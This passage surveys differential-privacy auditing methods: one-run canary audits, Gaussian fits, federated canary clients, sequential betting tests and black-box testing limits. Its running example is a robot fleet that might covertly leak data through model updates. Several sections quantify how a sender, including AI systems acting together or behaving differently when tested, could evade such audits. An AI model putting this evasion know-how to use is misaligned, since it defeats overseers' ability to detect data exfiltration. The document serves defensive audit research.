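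The bits in this method are the auditor's coin flips, one per canary. Xiang and colleagues use "channel capacity" to mean the most information a guess can carry about a coin flip at fixed error rates, when the auditor may choose how often to include the canary. They don't consider other codes. In the running example, the auditor's guesses would reveal about 109 bits from 1,000 canaries in separate updates, while a sender using the best code could convey at most 721 bits. An operator who reports 0.11 bits as the covert capacity of an update is therefore understating it almost sevenfold.

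### Accounting for the guesses left out

Suppose an auditor has a billion canaries and guesses only on the one with the highest score. That guess should almost certainly be right, even if the program is quite private. Under the 2023 theorem, it counts the same as any other guess, so a correct answer provides little information about the program's privacy.

In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) correct this with order statistics, the theory of ranked random values. They score each guess by how strongly the output favours one answer over the other. If an output is e^s times more likely under one answer, the guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^s).

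The auditor keeps the r guesses with the highest scores and uses the highest discarded score as a cutoff. Given the cutoff, the kept guesses behave like r independent draws from all possible scores above it, so their number of errors follows a binomial distribution with a known error rate. The cutoff varies from run to run, so the method averages over its possible values.

This calculation gives a much higher bound than the 2023 theorem. For 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510, with a true epsilon of 4.38, the bound rises from 2.68 to about 4.1. The calculation also works when a program uses only a random part of its data, as DP-SGD does. In a simulation with a million canaries, a sampling rate of 90% and a true epsilon of 1.88, it gave a bound of 1.83, compared with 0.52 from the 2023 method.

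The new bound also makes the number of guesses easier to choose. In a simulation with 100,000 canaries, the 2023 bound rose and then fell as the number of guesses grew, while the new bound kept rising. It is still best to leave out guesses that are close to random.

For real training on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 canaries and 500 guesses, the average bounds were as follows. Both methods used the same guesses.

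| Claimed epsilon | 2023 method | Order statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 2.34 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 4.56 |

In the second row, the average bound is higher than the theoretical epsilon, although a valid 95% bound should exceed the true epsilon in at most one audit in 20. Either the program leaked more than its theoretical epsilon, or the method overstated the leak.

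The method also assumes that knowing which of the other guesses were right does not make any guess more accurate than the claimed curve allows. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* includes a counterexample, a program that publishes all the coins with probability δ and nothing the rest of the time. If most of the guesses are right, the program has almost certainly published everything, which would make the remaining guess right too, and the bound fails. The researchers consider such programs too contrived to matter in real audits.

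One step in their general proof also looks doubtful. It replaces each guess the auditor kept with one from an independent channel that errs at the average rate, and treats this as an improvement. But the auditor kept those guesses because they were likely to be more accurate than average.

Neither problem arises if each canary has its own independent noise and the auditor scores it separately, because the canaries are then independent channels. Canaries in separate updates with fresh noise meet this condition. If canaries interact in a shared model, the auditor should treat the result as an estimate.

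### Fitting normal curves to the scores

All of these methods reduce the scores to right and wrong guesses. Agrawal and colleagues keep the scores themselves. Their audit requires access to every update and works as follows:

1. Plant Dirac canaries in one run, each with its own coin and coordinate.

2. For each canary, add up the values of its coordinate over all T training steps and divide by √T.

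3. Separate the scores of the included canaries from those of the excluded ones, and estimate the mean and standard deviation of each group.

4. Construct a 95% confidence region for these four numbers.

5. For every pair of normal distributions in the region, calculate the epsilon at the chosen delta. Report the smallest.

The scores of excluded canaries contain only noise, so they should follow a normal distribution exactly. An included canary also contributes its length C at every step that selects it. Over many steps, its score is also nearly normal, by the central limit theorem. If each of T steps selects an included canary with probability q, the canary's average score is √T × q × C. In the main experiment, T was 2,500, q was 0.0819, C was 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 2.62, so the average scores of the two groups were about 1.6 standard deviations apart.

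At a theoretical epsilon of 8, the method gave a bound of 6.7, compared with 4.7 for Mahloujifar and colleagues' method and 3.3 for the 2023 method. With 100 canaries, it gave a higher bound than the other two did with almost 2,500. The result depends on the training setup, though, and fell to 4.5 when the batch size was 1,024 instead of 4,096.

Agrawal and colleagues then introduced three faults into programs with a claimed epsilon of 8.

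| Fault | True epsilon | 2023 method | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Gaussian method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping norm | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice the planned training steps | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

Only the Gaussian method detected all three. The 2023 method could not have detected any of them, because it can't reach 8 with 5,000 canaries.

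### When the Gaussian model is wrong

The 95% confidence guarantee applies only to the epsilon of the fitted normal distributions. If the scores follow some other distribution, the program's real epsilon may be lower or higher.

The main risk is error in the tails of the distribution. At δ = 0.00001, epsilon depends on outputs that occur about one time in 100,000, but 5,000 canaries provide only about 2,500 scores in each group, so the method infers the tails from the middle of the distribution.

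Suppose an operator adds Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, to a single number and correctly claims a pure epsilon of 1. The mean scores with and without the canary are then 0.71 standard deviations apart. Two normal distributions that far apart have an epsilon of 2.9 at δ = 0.00001, so an audit with enough canaries would reject the true claim. The fitted epsilon can also be far too low, because a program that leaks a complete file on rare occasions could produce normally distributed scores throughout the audit.

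When Agrawal and colleagues checked their model, the scores of excluded canaries closely matched a normal distribution, except in the extreme tails, where there were few observations. They also calculated that the error from the central limit theorem was about 0.00000002 in the relevant part of the tail, far smaller than delta. But this calculation leaves out a remainder of order 1/T. With T = 2,500 steps, 1/T is 0.0004, or 40 times delta, so the calculation doesn't prove that the tail is accurate enough.

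The model also requires that the real training data contribute nothing along the canary's coordinate, and that every included canary have its full length C when a step selects it. A Dirac gradient guarantees the second condition. The first must be measured, and in these experiments any contribution was too small to detect.

The result also depends on the confidence region. The 6.7 comes from a bootstrap region, which the auditor builds by repeatedly resampling the scores. Its 95% coverage is approximate, and the approximation improves with more canaries. A simpler region, built from standard formulas for each mean and standard deviation, is valid for any number of canaries if the scores are normally distributed, but it gives lower results.

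For a planted update, the method amounts to estimating mu from the scores. This tests the claimed σ directly, without converting it to an epsilon at a tiny delta.

### Choosing among the methods

An auditor who wants to refute a stated epsilon with the fewest assumptions should use the 2023 method, with enough canaries that the lower bound it produces could exceed the stated value. If the operator states σ and each canary gets its own update with fresh noise, comparing the error counts with the Gaussian curve is more sensitive and still valid. The Gaussian fit gives the closest estimate of the actual leakage when the auditor has good reason to trust the shape of the noise.

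| Method | Access | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinke and colleagues | Every update or only the final model | Independent fair coins; number of guesses fixed in advance | Valid bound on epsilon, often far too low |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Every update or only the final model | As above, with a claim that specifies a trade-off curve | Valid test of the curve; epsilon is an estimate if the real curve has a different shape |
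| Xiang and colleagues, noisy channel | Every update in practice, to keep errors independent | Independent errors; no abstentions; a claimed curve | Valid test of the curve if errors are independent; otherwise an estimate |
| Xiang and colleagues, order statistics | Every update in practice | Other guesses give no extra help; a claimed curve | Valid test of the curve for canaries with separate, independent noise; otherwise an estimate |
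| Agrawal and colleagues | Every update | Normally distributed scores; no contribution from real data; canaries at full length | Approximate 95% bound if the model holds; otherwise an estimate |

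## Auditing a federated learning system while it operates

An auditor in a laboratory can train a model a thousand times on chosen data, but an auditor of a federated system in service has one run, which is rarely practical to repeat. In *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020) needed about three weeks to train one word-prediction model on the phones of people who use Gboard, Google's keyboard app.

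Because the data stay on the devices, the auditor also can't search them for copies of a canary or train reference models on similar examples. The auditor must also avoid exposing real users. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* points out that synthetic canaries help because an auditor can inspect and repeat them without putting anyone's data at risk.

Devices also take part irregularly. A phone joins a Gboard training round only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, and Google's scheduler gives lower priority to phones that have just taken part. Many privacy proofs assume that each round draws its participants at random from a population of known size, which gives a smaller epsilon. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated that epsilon would be 5.36 if this held for their estimated 4 million phones, but they declined to claim that figure because they couldn't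 verify the assumption.

Robots may also be switched off or out of range, so some updates may be missing. The auditor should wait until an update is ready for export before flipping the coin that decides whether to include a canary, so that the result can't affect whether the update is missing.

### Who can see an update without noise

| Who adds the noise | Who sees only noisy data | Who could read an update with little or no noise |
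|---|---|---|
| Each device, in full | Everyone outside the device | No one outside the device |
| Each device, a small share | Anyone who sees only the sum | Anyone who gets a single file |
| A sealed processor that adds up the updates | The server and everyone after it | Anyone who reads a file on its way to the processor |
| The server | Anyone who sees only the noisy sum or the trained model | The server, and anyone who intercepts a file |

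The difference is largest when devices cooperate. Suppose the 1,000 robots of the running example send clipped updates to a server, which adds noise with σ = 1 to their sum. A single robot can still convey at most 0.72 bits to someone who sees only the noisy sum. But if the same AI system runs on every robot, they can all send the same pattern, making the sum up to 1,000 times as long as C. The capacity formula then gives 500,000 bits a day.

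If each robot instead adds its own noise with σ = 1, the whole fleet can convey at most 721 bits a day, whether the receiver gets the separate files or only their sum. Federated guarantees often use one device as the privacy unit, so a small epsilon doesn't rule out a large leak from a fleet acting together.

### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of many updates but none of the individual ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used it for two Gboard models in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. Each phone clips its update to length C, scales and rotates it, and rounds every coordinate to a whole number. The server receives only the total, reverses the scaling and rotation, and adds noise. Rounding can make an update slightly longer than C, so the privacy calculation has to use the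 larger length.

The protocol also hides individual updates from an auditor at the server, who can't measure their lengths or tell which device sent a suspicious pattern. This matters because each phone clips its own update, and a modified device could skip that step. Xu and colleagues state their guarantee for well-behaved devices. An auditor of a robot fleet therefore has to test the clipping on the robots, before aggregation.

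A canary can still be detected in the total if the auditor knows its direction and the other updates hardly overlap with it.

### Canary clients

In federated learning, a participating device or site is called a client. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-Shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, add canary clients to the one real training run:

1. Give each canary client a random direction, a vector of length 1 drawn evenly from the unit sphere.

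2. Whenever a canary client takes part, have it return this vector, scaled to the clipping norm, in place of a trained update. In a live system, the auditor can replace the updates of a few real devices, so that the canaries follow the real pattern of participation.

3. Let the server add up the updates and apply noise as usual.

4. Compute the cosine of the angle between each canary and the output, which is their dot product divided by both lengths.

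5. Fit a normal distribution to these cosines, using their mean and standard deviation.

6. Compare it with N(0, 1/d), where d is the number of parameters. This is the distribution the cosines would have if the canaries had not taken part. Report the epsilon that separates the two distributions at the chosen delta.

The auditor can calculate the second distribution from geometry, without a run that leaves out the canaries. If we rotate the axes so that the output points along the first one, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical coordinate is about 1/√d. With a million parameters, that is 0.001, and a cosine above 0.005 occurs by chance about three times in 10 million. This probability comes from a normal approximation, which is already excellent at 1,000 parameters.

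For a single exported update with σ = 1, the noise makes the output about 1,000 times as long as C. An included canary therefore has an average cosine of 0.001, one standard deviation above zero, which again gives a mu of 1.

When a server adds up many updates, each canary client's update can have the full length C, so a thousand canaries can share a round. However, the real updates can lower the estimate of mu. If the updates from 1,000 robots all point in the same direction, their sum is as long as the noise vector, and the estimate falls from 1 to 0.71. If their directions are unrelated, the sum is about 32 times as long as C and has almost no effect on the estimate.

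Andrew and colleagues first checked the method on a single noisy sum, for which they could calculate the true epsilon. With 10 million parameters, about 3,200 canaries and a true epsilon of 1, the estimates averaged 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.07 over 50 simulations. With 10,000 parameters and 100 canaries, the average was 0.98, but the standard deviation was 0.41.

### Seeing every update or only the final model

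The main experiment simulated federated training of a 4.1-million-parameter word-prediction model on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each of the 341,000 clients took part in only one of the 2,048 rounds. Adding 1,000 canary clients lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The researchers used the method above for an observer who sees only the final model. For an observer who sees every update, they recorded each canary's highest cosine in any round and compared it with the highest cosines of another 1,000 canaries that never took part.

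| Noise multiplier | Theoretical epsilon | Estimate, all updates | 95% lower bound, all updates | Estimate, final model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 45,800 | 6.24 | 4.60 |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 6.24 | 1.97 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 5.05 | 1.18 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.69 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

Someone who receives a robot fleet's exported updates sees all of them, so the final-model estimates in the last column are of little use for auditing the fleet. At a noise multiplier of 0.0986, an operator who quoted the final-model estimate would report 1.18 instead of the 89.4 estimated from all the updates.

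Andrew and colleagues stress that the estimates are not confidence bounds. In the second row, for example, the estimate of 382 is higher than the theoretical maximum of 300. The lower bound in the fourth column comes from counting errors, and with 1,000 canaries it can't exceed 6.24.

An estimate can also be far too low. In the last row, a canary's score in its own round is about 4.3 standard deviations above zero. But the highest of 2,048 pure-noise scores is typically about 3.4 standard deviations above zero, so searching all the rounds hides most of the signal. The theoretical value of 30 assumes that the observer knows the right round. An auditor of daily exports knows it and should score each canary only against the update that may contain it.

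The estimate also rose sharply when each canary took part two, four or eight times. A robot that exports an update every day takes part far more often than that.

### Crafted canaries and estimates for each round

An earlier method, *CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022), assumes a weaker sender, who can choose the training data on one device but can't alter the training code. It simulates other clients with public data and adjusts a training example until its gradient is nearly at right angles to the simulated clients' updates and at least as long as the clipping norm. Crafting the example took less than ten minutes on a laptop.

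They then freeze the model and run 100 mock rounds, each with newly selected clients, and include the canary at random in about half. They use the dot products to calculate error rates and an epsilon for one round. They convert this epsilon into an equivalent noise level and use standard privacy accounting to extend it over the training run. They repeat the test at intervals.

The single-round estimates were four to five times lower than the theoretical values. For an image classifier trained on celebrity photographs with a theoretical epsilon of 50, the estimated total epsilon was about 6.

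Andrew and colleagues compared CANIFE with the cosine method on small pictures of clothing, in a test where the theoretical epsilon was 34.5. CANIFE's estimate averaged 0.88, but a separate attack with random canaries gave a lower bound of 1.82, so CANIFE's estimate was too low. The cosine method gave 6.8, which is plausible but could be too high.

CANIFE's accounting also assumes that each round samples its clients at random, which live systems rarely do. With 100 mock rounds, its epsilon estimate for one round can't exceed 3.89, which is too low to refute the running example's claim of 4.38. Its crafted examples are useful mainly if the robots' training code is secure and only the data are suspect.

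### Testing as the updates arrive

An auditor of a running system will want to check the evidence every day and stop once it is strong enough. With an ordinary test, this produces too many false alarms. In *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy*, Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues (2026) simulated an analyst who repeats a test with a 5% false alarm rate after every new observation. After 200 observations, the analyst had raised a false alarm in about 24% of the simulations, and a false alarm is certain if the testing never ends.

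Sequential tests limit the overall chance of a false alarm across all the auditor's checks. The test in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2025) works like betting against the operator's claim. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. If the claim is true, no betting strategy can make the stake grow on average, and the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality.

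This principle gives a simple test of the claim that σ = 1 for the daily update:

1. Start an account at 1.

2. For each update, flip a fair coin to decide whether to plant a canary, then guess from the output whether it is there.

3. Multiply the account by 1.217 if the guess is right and by 0.514 if it is wrong.

4. Reject the claim if the account ever reaches 20.

The multipliers come from comparing two noise levels. If σ is 0.5, the best guess is right 84.1% of the time, and if σ is 1, it is right 69.1% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1.217, and dividing the error rates in the same order gives 0.514. If the claim is true, and the coin and the noise are fresh each time, the account can't grow on average, however much the robot's own updates change from day to day.

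With σ = 0.5, the account reaches 20 after a little over 50 guesses on average, while the fixed test described earlier needed about 90 guesses. Sixteen correct guesses in a row are enough to bring the account to 20.

These multipliers can miss smaller faults. If σ is 0.9, the account shrinks on average. The auditor can instead bet half the stake on σ = 0.5 and half on σ = 0.9, then add the two accounts together. Detection then takes about 60 guesses if σ is 0.5 and 4,200 if it is 0.9. González and colleagues' method adjusts its bets as results come in.

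A fleet of 1,000 robots provides enough guesses on the first day, but if all the robots share one account, it can hide a fault in a single robot. If the auditor keeps a separate account for each robot, up to 50 could raise false alarms. Raising the threshold from 20 to 20,000 keeps the overall risk of any false alarm at 5%, but detecting a robot with half the claimed noise then takes about 170 days.

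The auditor can stop at any time but must not reset an account to 1 after a bad month, because every restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

The two published methods use more general statistics than right and wrong guesses. González and colleagues detected a non-private training program after an average of 60 to 75 observations when the claimed epsilon for one step was 0.01 or 0.1. But their statistic works poorly for epsilon above about 0.6, and even 2,500 observations established an epsilon of only 0.59.

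Kutta and colleagues test a complete trade-off curve, so their method also works for larger values. It tracks the two error rates and rejects the privacy claim when they fall below the curve by a margin wide enough to allow for any number of checks. They tried it on scores from one training run with 10,000 canaries, where the theoretical upper bound on mu was 1.4. In 250 repetitions on resampled scores, the test never rejected a claim of 1.4, and it rejected a claim of 1.1 more than 99.5% of the time, using fewer than 3,000 canaries on average. The false alarm guarantee is approximate and assumes that the scores are nearly independent.

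### Canary tests in production

Ramaswamy and colleagues planted canaries while training a Spanish word-prediction model on real phones, with 20,000 participants in each of 2,000 rounds. They put 27 canaries, each a phrase of five random words, on 189 simulated phones that trained alongside the real ones. Each phrase appeared on 1, 4 or 16 of the simulated phones and made up 1, 14 or 200 of the 200 sentences on each one.

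After training, they ranked each phrase's last three words among 2 million random alternatives, given the phrase's first two words. The table shows the best rank among the three phrases in each group.

| Phones sharing the phrase | 1 copy per phone | 14 copies per phone | 200 copies per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 637,000 | 1,600 | 270,000 |
| 4 | 281,000 | 1 | 263 |
| 16 | 3,700 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers also tried to extract the phrases by asking for the model's five most likely continuations of the first two words. This failed for every phrase that was on only one phone. It worked for one of the three phrases that were on four phones with 14 copies per phone, and for all six that were on 16 phones with at least 14 copies per phone.

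Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model had memorized very little from any single phone. The rank of 1,600 is a partial exception, because its exposure of about 10 bits would occur by chance less than 1% of the time among nine single-phone phrases. The simulated phones took part about 1,150 times each, 10 to 100 times as often as real ones, so the test probably overstated the risk to ordinary users.

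The result for 16 phones raises more concern about covert messages, because anyone who knew a canary's first two words could narrow the other three down to five candidates using only the finished model. Three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 amount to about 40 bits.

This was a test of memorization, and there was no formal epsilon to refute. Google first deployed a Gboard model with a formal guarantee in February 2022, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). The training algorithm, DP-FTRL, doesn't need random sampling of devices. It adds noise to running totals of the updates, so the noise is correlated from one round to the next. The betting test above requires fresh noise in each round, so it can't be applied to such a system without changes. Agrawal and colleagues have extended their Gaussian audit to algorithms of this kind.

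Xu and colleagues later trained more than twenty Gboard models with values of rho between 0.2 and 2. For the model used in Spain, rho fell from 0.81 to 0.35, mainly because a timer made phones wait longer before taking part again. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* gives the corresponding claimed epsilons as 8.9 and 5.37, at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰.

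With a rho of 0.35, one phone whose updates are correctly clipped can convey at most 0.5 bits over the whole training run. For 16 phones acting together, the limit is 16² times as high, or 129 bits.

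## What a passed audit fails to rule out

Suppose an auditor plants 1,000 canaries, gets about half of the guesses right and reports a lower bound of zero on epsilon. A program that reveals 500 bits about those canaries in a single run can produce the same result, so the operator can't conclude from it that little can leak.

Researchers who publish audits give similar warnings about their own results. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) measures privacy by how well a model withstands a set of current attacks, and describes the result as "not a formal security guarantee against all possible privacy attacks". *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) attributes the large gap between its theoretical and empirical epsilon to causes described earlier, such as attacks that lack access to gradients.

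### Leaks that hardly improve the guesses

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) shows the best accuracy that any auditor can reach in a single run. It identifies three gaps between what such an audit can detect and the true epsilon, and illustrates each with a small program. None of the three programs has a finite pure epsilon, yet the auditor's guesses can be barely more accurate than chance.

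Name and Shame picks one record at random and publishes it. The auditor then knows whether that canary was included, but nothing about the others. With 1,000 canaries and a guess on each, the average accuracy is 50.05%. Guessing only on the exposed canary gives one correct answer out of one, but a random guess would also be right half the time. Epsilon depends on the worst-protected record, but an audit needs many exposed canaries to put a confident bound on it. A sender can get around the random choice by writing the same message into every record. If a robot published one of its 150 demonstrations this way, each release would contain a full demonstration's worth of hidden data.

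All or Nothing publishes its whole input with probability p and a blank otherwise. The guesses are perfect in the first case and coin tosses in the second, so the best average accuracy is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1/2 = 1/2 + p/2.

For p = 0.01, the auditor's expected accuracy is 50.5%. In one run out of a hundred the auditor gets every guess right and the leak is obvious, but in the other 99 there is nothing to find. Keinan and colleagues note that every method with a limited number of runs has this problem.

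XOR outputs only the parity of its input bits, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. With two or more canaries, the parity is unrelated to any single coin, so each guess has a 50% chance of being right. Someone who knows all the other coins can work out the last one with certainty, and differential privacy is meant to protect against such an observer. The auditor in a one-run audit doesn't know the other coins, because all the coins are random at once. This is the most extreme form of the interference between canaries described earlier.

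A program can publish many parities, each revealing one bit. Xor-in-Pairs, another example from the same paper, groups its inputs into pairs and publishes the parity of each pair. With 1,000 canaries it reveals 500 bits, but every guess about whether a canary was included still has only a 50% chance of being right. A program that publishes the exact number of included canaries is a more ordinary case, since many statistics are counts.

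| Program, with 1,000 canaries | Best average accuracy | Bits revealed about the coins | Bits available to a sender who sets every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and Shame | 50.05% | 1 | One whole record |
| All or Nothing, p = 0.01 | 50.5% | 10 on average | 1% of the input on average |
| XOR | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Xor-in-Pairs | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| Exact count | 51.3% | 6 | 10 |

With 1,000 guesses, an auditor needs at least 527 correct ones to report any bound above zero at 95% confidence. An auditor who knows only the exact number of canaries included would get about 513 right on average, which is too few.

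Keinan and colleagues changed the audit in a way that can expose Xor-in-Pairs. After guessing or abstaining on each canary, the auditor sees its true coin before moving on to the next. The proof by Steinke and colleagues still applies because it limits the accuracy of each guess given all the earlier coins. The auditor abstains on one canary in each pair, sees its coin and works out the other. All 500 guesses are right, which gives a lower bound of 5.1. Against a single parity of all 1,000 coins, the same method gives only one useful guess.

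Showing the auditor all the other coins before every guess can make the audit overstate epsilon. Consider a program that publishes the parity of its inputs but flips it a quarter of the time, which gives it an epsilon of 1.1. An auditor who knew all the other coins would get all 1,000 guesses right in 75% of runs, and the usual calculation would wrongly give an epsilon of at least 5.8.

### When one run is enough

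For a given output, each canary has its own privacy loss, calculated from probabilities averaged over the other canaries' coins. For pure privacy (δ = 0), Keinan and colleagues prove that a one-run audit can approach the true epsilon if and only if the number of canaries with a loss close to epsilon grows without limit as the auditor adds more canaries. Name and Shame never exposes more than one canary, and XOR exposes none.

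Programs that process each input separately always meet this condition. Canaries in separate updates with fresh noise are close to this case, which is a good reason to plant them that way. The auditor still has to leave out the unclear scores. If a program adds Laplace noise to each input with a true epsilon of 4, an auditor who guesses on every canary is right at most 93.2% of the time, so the bound on epsilon levels off at 2.6 however many canaries there are.

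Keinan and colleagues audited DP-SGD in a small simulation with 1,000 parameters and 100 steps, where each step selected a canary with probability 1/10. The theoretical epsilon was 2 at δ = 0.00001, and each audit used 100 guesses. Conditions favoured the auditor, who planted gradients and saw every update, and there was no real training data to disturb the scores.

With one canary per coordinate, the lower bound averaged 0.45 over 100 experiments. With four per coordinate it rose to 0.60, because the auditor could pick the 100 clearest scores from 4,000 canaries instead of 1,000. Adding more canaries eventually lowered the bound, because the interference between them outweighed the benefit of having more scores to choose from.

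A hundred guesses would have given a bound of 3.5 if all had been correct, so the number of guesses did not keep the result below 2. An operator who falsely claimed an epsilon of 1 for this program would usually have passed the audit.

Repeated audits of a single canary don't have the interference problem. Keinan and colleagues prove that, with enough runs, these audits can approach the true epsilon of any program. But they prove only that a suitable choice of inputs and distinguisher exists, and that choice can depend on the program and even on its epsilon. An auditor who doesn't know how a system leaks can't tell whether the chosen canary is the right one.

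### One failure in 11 million updates

All or Nothing matters most for the running example, because an update file is large. Suppose the export software works correctly almost always, but occasionally a fault lets the sender fill the whole file, which holds 8 million bits. To keep the average from such failures below 0.72 bits per update, the failure rate has to be below

0.72 / 8,000,000 = 0.00000009,

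or nine in 100 million. That is one failure in about 11 million updates.

If failures are independent and each update fails with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n updates is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So after n clean updates, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below nine in 100 million takes about 33 million clean updates.

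A fleet of 1,000 robots that each export one update a day would need 91 years to produce 33 million updates. A test bench could produce them much sooner, since at 1 megabyte each they total 33 terabytes. An operator who claims a limit of ten bits per update needs fewer. If correct noise already allows 0.72 bits, failures may add 9.28, so about 2.6 million clean updates are enough, which the fleet could export in seven years.

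Counting wrong guesses about canaries is a far worse way to detect such failures. With p = 0.00001, the failures carry the 80 bits per update calculated earlier, but they lower the auditor's error rate from 30.9% by only 0.0003 percentage points, even if every guess during a failure is right. Detecting a change that small would take about 240 billion guesses. A valid audit also could not reject a plain All or Nothing program for violating a claim with a delta of 0.00001, because at p = 0.00001 the program satisfies that claim.

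The figure of 33 million assumes that the auditor can recognize a failure, but encrypted data can look exactly like noise. It also assumes that the updates are independent. A thousand robots that run the same software on the same day share many possible causes of failure, so their updates may provide much less evidence than a thousand separate tests.

The remaining assumption is that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate only under the conditions in which the auditor collected the updates. If the system can behave differently in deployment, for whatever reason, no number of clean tests can limit the failure rate there.

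### Coins are not codes

An audit decides whether to include each canary by an independent coin flip. This makes its confidence level valid, but it also limits the audit to testing one simple code, with one on/off choice per canary. A sender and an accomplice can instead agree on a list of complete on/off sequences, as in De's construction. Testing every such list is impossible even for short messages, because twenty on/off choices allow about a million sequences, and there are more than 10^3,400 ways to choose 1,000 of them as a code.

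The auditor can miss a major fault in the clipping code. Suppose the software limits each coordinate to size C instead of limiting the length of the whole update. The auditor plants a canary in each of the million coordinates, using separate updates for each. Every canary comes out with length C, and at σ = 1 every test gives the claimed mu of 1, so the auditor doesn't detect the fault.

A sender can use all the coordinates at once by writing +C or −C in each. At σ = 1, each coordinate carries about 0.49 bits to a receiver who keeps the scores, so the whole update carries about 490,000 bits. The spread canary recommended earlier would have exposed this particular fault, but passing the single-coordinate tests does not show that another pattern is needed.

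The capacity formula avoids this search, but only if the clipping and noise are what the operator says they are.

### What a black-box tester can verify

An auditor could also work without canaries, by collecting outputs until there are enough to decide whether a program meets its claimed guarantee. Gilbert and McMillan studied how many outputs this takes. Their tester chooses inputs, runs the program repeatedly and then accepts or rejects the claim. It must be right at least two times in three, both when the program meets the guarantee and when it misses it by more than a margin α.

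No number of runs fixed in advance is enough to verify pure differential privacy for every program. Suppose two programs can produce a certain rare output. On input A, both produce it once in a billion runs. On input B, the sound program produces it twice in a billion runs, and the faulty one produces it once in a billion billion. The sound program's epsilon is 0.69 and the faulty one's is 20.7, but a tester needs about a billion runs to see the rare output and tell them apart. The output could always be rarer, which would require even more runs.

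Sufficiently rare outputs don't count under approximate privacy, so testing is possible but demanding. In the table, n is the number of possible outputs and β is the probability of the least likely one. The margin α is measured in epsilon for pure privacy and in delta for approximate privacy. The counts are per input tested and omit constant factors.

| Guarantee | Outputs only | With a full description that the tester doesn't trust |
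|---|---|---|
| Pure | No finite number | At least 1/(βα²), at most ln(n)/(α²β²) |
| Approximate | At least about n and at least 1/α², at most n/α² | At most √n/α² |

For a program that outputs a single 8-bit number, n is 256. To check a delta of 0.00001 with a margin of the same size, a tester without a description needs at least 10 billion runs, and up to 2.6 trillion. With a description, 160 billion are enough. An update of 8 million bits has 2^8,000,000 possible values, and even the square root of that number has 1.2 million digits.

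The description helps because checking a stated distribution requires fewer outputs than estimating an unknown one. The tester calculates whether the described program would be private, then checks whether the real outputs match the description, and rejects if either check fails. An operator therefore gains nothing by supplying a false description. For pure privacy, the description makes testing possible only if every output is reasonably likely. With 256 possible outputs, each having a probability of at least one in a thousand, verifying epsilon to within 0.1 takes between 100,000 and 550 million runs.

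Gilbert and McMillan prove, however, that knowing the software's average output for each input doesn't make pure differential privacy any easier to verify. An operator who explains what the software computes, but not how the noise is distributed, therefore hasn't helped an auditor check that guarantee.

Some privacy guarantees may fail for a small share of randomly chosen inputs. Without a description of the algorithm, an auditor can efficiently verify only guarantees that allow failures on both rare outputs and rare inputs. Such a guarantee may be acceptable for hospital records, which nobody chooses in order to defeat it. But a sender hiding data in a model update chooses the input, so a guarantee that holds for 99.9% of random inputs offers little protection.

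### Why easy verification implies a weak guarantee

Gilbert and McMillan also prove that a guarantee that a tester can verify efficiently is one that an attacker can break efficiently. The argument turns the tester into an attack:

1. Suppose the tester needs r outputs for each input. Take any program that misses the guarantee by more than the margin, and a pair of inputs, A and B, on which it does so.

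2. An attacker who has a description of the program receives r outputs, all from A or all from B, and wants to know which.

3. The attacker uses the description to generate another r outputs from A, and gives both batches to the tester.

4. If the unknown input was A, the two batches have the same distribution. That is perfect privacy, so the tester accepts at least two times in three.

5. If it was B, the tester rejects at least two times in three.

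The attacker therefore identifies the input from r outputs. If r is small, programs that narrowly fail to meet the guarantee reveal their inputs after only a few outputs, and programs that narrowly meet it can't protect their inputs much better.

This is less discouraging for the running example, because σ = 1 is a weak guarantee by the standards of data protection. A single output lets an attacker tell with 69.1% accuracy whether a known pattern is present. At σ = 100, the attacker would need about 7,400 outputs from the same input to be right two times in three, and a general-purpose tester of that guarantee would need at least roughly as many.

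### Estimating epsilon without assumptions

Even a rough estimate of epsilon is no easier to obtain than a tester's yes-or-no answer. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2022) proves this for local differential privacy, in which each device adds its own noise, as the robots do. For any estimator, precision and confidence level, there is a program for which the estimator doesn't reach that precision with that confidence.

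The result holds even if the auditor's requirements are weak, such as an estimate within 5 of the true epsilon with 10% confidence. It also holds if the auditor can take any number of samples and decide along the way when to stop, again because an output can be so rare that the auditor stops before it appears.

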